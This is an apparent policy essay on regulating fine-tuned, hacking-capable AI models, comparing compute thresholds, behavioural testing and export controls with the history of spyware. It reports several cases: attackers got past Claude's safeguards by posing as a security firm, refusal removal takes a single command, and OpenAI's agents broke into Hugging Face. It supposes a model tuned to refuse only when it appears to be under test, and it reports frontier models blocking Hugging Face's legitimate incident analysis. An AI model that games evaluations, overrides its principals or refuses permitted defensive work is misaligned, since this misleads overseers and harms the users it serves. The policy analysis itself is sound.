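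Suppose a company takes a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and tunes it for hacking with another 10²². The tuning adds 0.01 per cent to the original compute. The EU threshold, one third of the original, is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 3,000 times what the tuning used. The American threshold, 25 per cent, is 2,500 times what the tuning used. A thousand such tunings in succession would add only 10 per cent and cross neither threshold.

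That small addition allows a lot of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a trillion-parameter model, 10²² operations cover roughly 1.7 billion tokens, more text than ten thousand full-length books contain. OpenAI's figures for GPT‑5.6 Sol and its cyber version show how far further training can move a model towards compliance. People who only want to remove refusals need even less computation, since the free program that appeared in November 2025 does it with one command.

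The table applies each text to this company. The weights are closed unless it says otherwise.

| Text | What happens to the tuned model |
|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, tuned from closed weights | Stays controlled, because the original was |
| US rule of January 2025, tuned from published weights | Exempt, because the original was |
| EU guidelines | The company does not become a provider by tuning |
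| China's draft | May need a licence for its hacking ability, unless the technology is already public |

The American answers don't depend on the tuning, and the EU's depends only on how much tuning was done. Only the Chinese draft could treat the tuned model differently because it had become good at finding flaws, and the draft's exemption for public technology would presumably still cover a cyber model whose maker had posted the weights.

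Regulators had good reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against electricity and chip records. The Wassenaar entries on intrusion software have no such number, and exporters have argued about their meaning since 2013. Compute was also a fair guide to the capability of a whole model, which 4E091 was meant to measure. But it doesn't measure how readily a model complies with hacking requests, which is the main difference between a cyber-permissive derivative and its parent.

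A test of behaviour would fit derivatives better. An official could give the original and the tuned version the same set of hacking requests, and treat the tuned version as a new item if its answers differed by more than a stated amount. In 2025 BIS was already prepared to use benchmarks to find the best published model. But results vary with how testers set up the exercise, as OpenAI's scores on ExploitGym apparently did between June and November. A company could also tune a model to refuse whenever it appeared to be under test. And a hobbyist who removes the refusals from a downloaded model is unlikely to submit it for testing.

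## Whether the history of spyware applies to fine-tuned models

Testing how a tuned model behaves would still make the model the thing that officials regulate. The record of exploits and spyware gives them a reason to regulate something else. The argument from that record has four premises:

1. Hacking tools that institutions want become ordinary products, whatever their origin.
2. Controls that define the item catch the wrong things or fall behind.
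3. A licence restrains little when the licensor gains from the sale.
4. Fine-tuned models share the features that made the first three statements true.

If all four hold, rules for fine-tuned models should attach to customers, access and use more than to the model.

The Atlantic Council, whose researchers mapped the spyware trade, has compared the spyware and AI markets. It argues that in both, lists of named companies and countries stay fixed while corporate structures keep changing. It thinks controls based only on names are already out of date, though it does not want governments to drop export controls on frontier AI.

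### Origin and demand

Few of the products in this trade began with criminals, and nobody has identified a customer for the most likely exception, Cyberspike's suite, so there is little evidence that a tool's origin makes no difference. The premise that every tool institutions wanted became a product may also be true by definition, if the only proof that they wanted a tool is that they bought it.

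Both problems go away if the premise is only that lawful sellers appear when police forces, spies or security teams want a capability, even one that criminals also use. An incident in July 2026 shows this kind of demand without relying on sales. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff needed a model to analyse the intrusion, which meant showing it real attack commands and exploit code. Frontier models blocked the work because their developers could not tell a victim from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

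GLM‑5.2 was an ordinary commercial release. Hugging Face wanted a model that would answer its requests, and a lawful company already offered one, so nobody had a reason to make an illicit model look legitimate.

### Defining the item

The June 2026 directive named Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT‑5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it more often, and the directive covered a later Mythos model, so the two companies' products were not equally capable. But a foreign attacker who lost access to Anthropic's models could still use GPT‑5.5.

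Export limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines are the best counterexample. Cody accepts that they have slowed China's acquisition of computing power, because the machines are heavy and few companies make them. *The open weight paradox* likewise describes Wassenaar-type controls as reasonably effective for physical, traceable goods. That success doesn't extend to weights, which are as easy to copy as any other file.

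Definitions have still helped somewhat in controlling software. Munich prosecutors could charge FinFisher's managers only because the law listed their product. But the Wassenaar definition could not distinguish a tester's tool from a spy's, and BIS made its version tolerable in 2021 by adding an exception that depends on the recipient and the use. Officials therefore need a definition to have jurisdiction and facts about the customer to decide a case. For AI models, even jurisdiction is uncertain. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, how the multilateral standards apply to models is open to interpretation.

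### Licensors with an interest

Italy's trade ministry gave way when Hacking Team protested, and Israel renewed Saudi Arabia's Pegasus licence after a telephone call. But two governments have also made large refusals. Israel shortened its list of approved destinations, although its own companies lost sales. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two of the country's leading AI models, at obvious cost to an American company.

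A government can evidently gain more from refusing a sale than from making it. But Israel acted in the same month that Washington blacklisted NSO, and Lutnick acted because he feared that foreign military intelligence would use the models, so each government was protecting its own interests. Neither decision was based on the harm the tools might do to journalists, dissidents or hacked companies, and both governments could reverse themselves when their interests changed, as Lutnick did within 18 days. The premise is more accurate in a narrower form, that a licence reliably protects whoever grants it and protects other people when their interests coincide.

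In that form it applies directly to vetted access, where the company that approves the customer also sends the bill.

### How far a tuned model resembles spyware

Fine-tuned models resemble spyware in some ways. Testers and thieves want the same output, institutions will pay for it, and anyone who gets hold of the weights can copy them. How well the rest of the comparison holds depends on where the model runs.

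A developer that hosts a model can watch how its customers use it, which spyware vendors say they cannot do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it was confident worked for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an attack on about 30 companies and government bodies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and human operators stepped in at four to six decision points in each cycle. Anthropic found the operation in its own records, whereas outsiders needed infected phones, a leak and several lawsuits to learn anything comparable about spyware customers.

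The same case shows how little a hosted model's developer may know about who is using it. According to Cody, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a reputable security firm doing authorised tests. Blocked users can also return under other names. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after the developers tightened their controls. The ability to monitor use is still a large advantage of hosted models over spyware, but monitoring works mostly after the harm has begun.

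Published weights are harder to control than spyware. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall them or keep their safeguards in place. A leaked exploit loses its value as people install the fix, but a model doesn't depend on a single flaw and can be used to find new ones. The advantage it gives attackers may shrink as defenders search the same software with better models, but that will take longer and depends on how many defenders do it.

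The fourth premise therefore does not hold for all fine-tuned models. Published or stolen weights share the features of leaked hacking tools and are harder to deal with. Hosted derivatives lack the most troublesome of those features because their developer can monitor their use and stop it.

Rules about customers, access and use work best for hosted models, which resemble spyware least. They hardly work for published weights, which resemble it most, because people can download the weights without becoming customers. The last enforceable decision about an open model is made before its release, so it has to be based on the model itself rather than its users.

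### Khawam's chokepoints

Joe Khawam (2026), a lawyer at the Law Reform Institute who used to advise the US State Department on export controls, makes a similar distinction in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls still work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a company or object that officials can reach and that everybody who wants something has to go through.

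Khawam's other articles suggest where control might be possible. One place is the company that hosts a closed model, since it can screen users and restrict what they get. In Just Security, however, he warned against expecting too much from this, because users can lie about their location and nationality, and an expert may need hours to decide whether a single answer contains controlled information. Control is easier inside the company, where staff may use versions without the public safeguards. Universities and defence contractors already handle controlled research by logging access and by screening and training staff, and AI laboratories could do the same.

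Another chokepoint is the firm that copies a hosted model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The copy can gain much of the original's skill without anyone stealing its weights. In Just Security, Khawam proposed that the government use its existing legal powers, including those of BIS, against such firms and escalate in phases until they change their behaviour. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that large-scale copying still takes substantial computing power, so chip controls also limit it.

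The spyware record supports this approach, because measures worked where a known company had something to lose. FinFisher had bank accounts in Munich, and hosting companies wanted to get rid of criminals' Cobalt Strike servers. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from a small downloaded model doesn't depend on any such company, because the model needs neither a host nor a controlled chip.

### Whether denial helps rivals

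Alvin Wang Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, think that denying models to foreigners is self-defeating because it drives customers and competitors towards open models that Washington cannot control. They concede that a Mythos-class model could, if its guardrails failed, give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile banks and infrastructure.

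Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released GLM‑5.2 the day after the June directive and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They attribute this partly to chip controls, which they say pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient alternative and give it away.

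Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the directive affected its marketing and perhaps the release date. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must have come earlier, and low prices explain it at least as well as distrust of Washington does. Nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be now if they could have bought every chip they wanted. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, in Just Security, argues more carefully that controls gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It reports that developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen.

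Withholding the strongest models may help even if every rival eventually catches up, because defenders with vetted access could use the delay to find and fix flaws. Uren cites a study by the AI Security Institute that found leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument about customers is more persuasive. A foreign business that lost Fable without warning has a sensible reason to move to a model that nobody can switch off, where the developer's logs and checks no longer cover it. A government that wants to regulate customers, access and use therefore has an interest in keeping people on hosted models, and abrupt bans work against that.

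They propose instead to keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They note that more than 700 Chinese generative models had completed a compulsory filing by the end of 2025, and China's industry is still advancing.

### The case for firmer control

American officials and legislators who want firmer control base their case on the copying of AI models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make. A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the act would require assessments of copying attacks and a public list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions on them. In July the Treasury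 Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

Other bills have targeted the models themselves. The ENFORCE Act, which the American Action Forum describes as one attempt to close gaps in export law, would have extended BIS's export authority to advanced AI. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all exports of AI models to China and all imports of them from China, including open models. Officials may feel they already have enough power over hosted models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the withdrawal of the 2025 rule on weights left the underlying legal authority intact.

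There is a serious security argument for these measures, since checking the customers of a hosted cyber model achieves little if an attacker can download something nearly as good and remove its safeguards. But the proposed sanctions punish copying, which may not be the main reason the downloadable models are so capable. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has good reason to complain about distillation, doubted that it could explain the performance of Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot AI released in July. If Chinese developers can build such models largely by themselves, sanctions would slow them less than Kratsios implies.

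Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it stands to gain from limits on free ones.

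Firmer control is better when it applies to models regardless of their country of origin. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require every model, including open-weight ones, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. A similar article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that there is no reason to exempt them from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

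### Five options for derivatives

The main proposals for governing fine-tuned models all resemble measures that governments or companies have already tried, and each would miss at least one kind of case.

| Option | Past control it resembles | Case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control of weights before release | American licensing of encryption in the 1990s | A model that passes and that somebody then tunes for hacking |
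| Duties on hosting services | Takedowns of cracked Cobalt Strike servers | An uncensored model on a laptop |
| Customer checks under public supervision | Singapore's licence for penetration testers | An approved employee who sells the exploits, as Peter Williams did |
| End-use rules | The ban on unauthorised use in BIS's cyber exception | A downloader whom nobody can observe |
| Developer liability | WhatsApp's suit against NSO | An anonymous tuner with no assets |

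**Control before release** is the only option that applies to open weights while someone can still withhold them. The encryption precedent is discouraging. American officials investigated Phil Zimmermann for spreading his email-encryption program, and by 1996 the government had moved most commercial encryption to looser controls. A review of weights would face the same free-speech objections, and it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing. A review could still be worthwhile for the few strongest models. Just Security's earlier article *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing risk model by model and giving only vetted researchers the most dangerous ones. To account for derivatives, examiners should remove a model's refusals and tune it for hacking themselves before they judge it, because a stranger can remove the refusals from the developer's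 version in an afternoon.

**Duties on hosting services** would cover more than the laptop problem suggests, because stronger models tend to be larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, while an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes. Most people who want the stronger model will have to use someone else's computers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that miss their aims, but it says firms that provide access are often the best placed to act. Proposals in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Blanket liability would be a mistake because it would push hosts to refuse incident responders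 as well as criminals. Requiring hosts to know who is renting a hacking model and to act on reports of abuse is closer to what worked against misuse of Cobalt Strike.

**Customer checks under public supervision** would answer the complaint that the company approving customers is also selling to them. Companies would still examine applicants, but an outside body would set the criteria, see the refusals and hear appeals, including those of freelancers who cannot now apply for the upper tiers. The supervisor would need rules of its own. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has neither a standard process for evaluating frontier models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is not even clear which models the government's unpublished framework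 covers. A supervisor that works in secret and can choose twenty customers by name is hard to distinguish from a second licensor with its own interests.

**End-use rules** depend on someone seeing how the model is used. A developer that hosts a model can enforce a ban on attacking strangers' networks, though the case of the false security firm showed the limits of this. When people download the weights, the developer mostly has to trust them to comply. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues think this gave little practical protection. Such rules can still help afterwards by giving prosecutors a charge against a company that knowingly supplied a tuned model for break-ins. As in the convictions of Grubbs and Huddleston, prosecutors would look for evidence in what the seller told the buyers.

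**Developer liability** would not require a licensing office or a list. *The open weight paradox* recommends that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm, along the lines of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That directive treats software as a product, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. WhatsApp could identify NSO as its attacker, but an exploit can seldom be traced to the model that wrote it. Courts would also have to decide what a developer could foresee. Thousands of uncensored derivatives are already on Hugging Face, so a company that publishes capable weights should expect someone to remove the refusals. If courts count that as foreseeable, developers would be liable for harm done with anyone's modified version, and few would risk publishing a strong model. If they don't, liability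 would fall on whoever did the tuning, who may be a hobbyist known only by a username.
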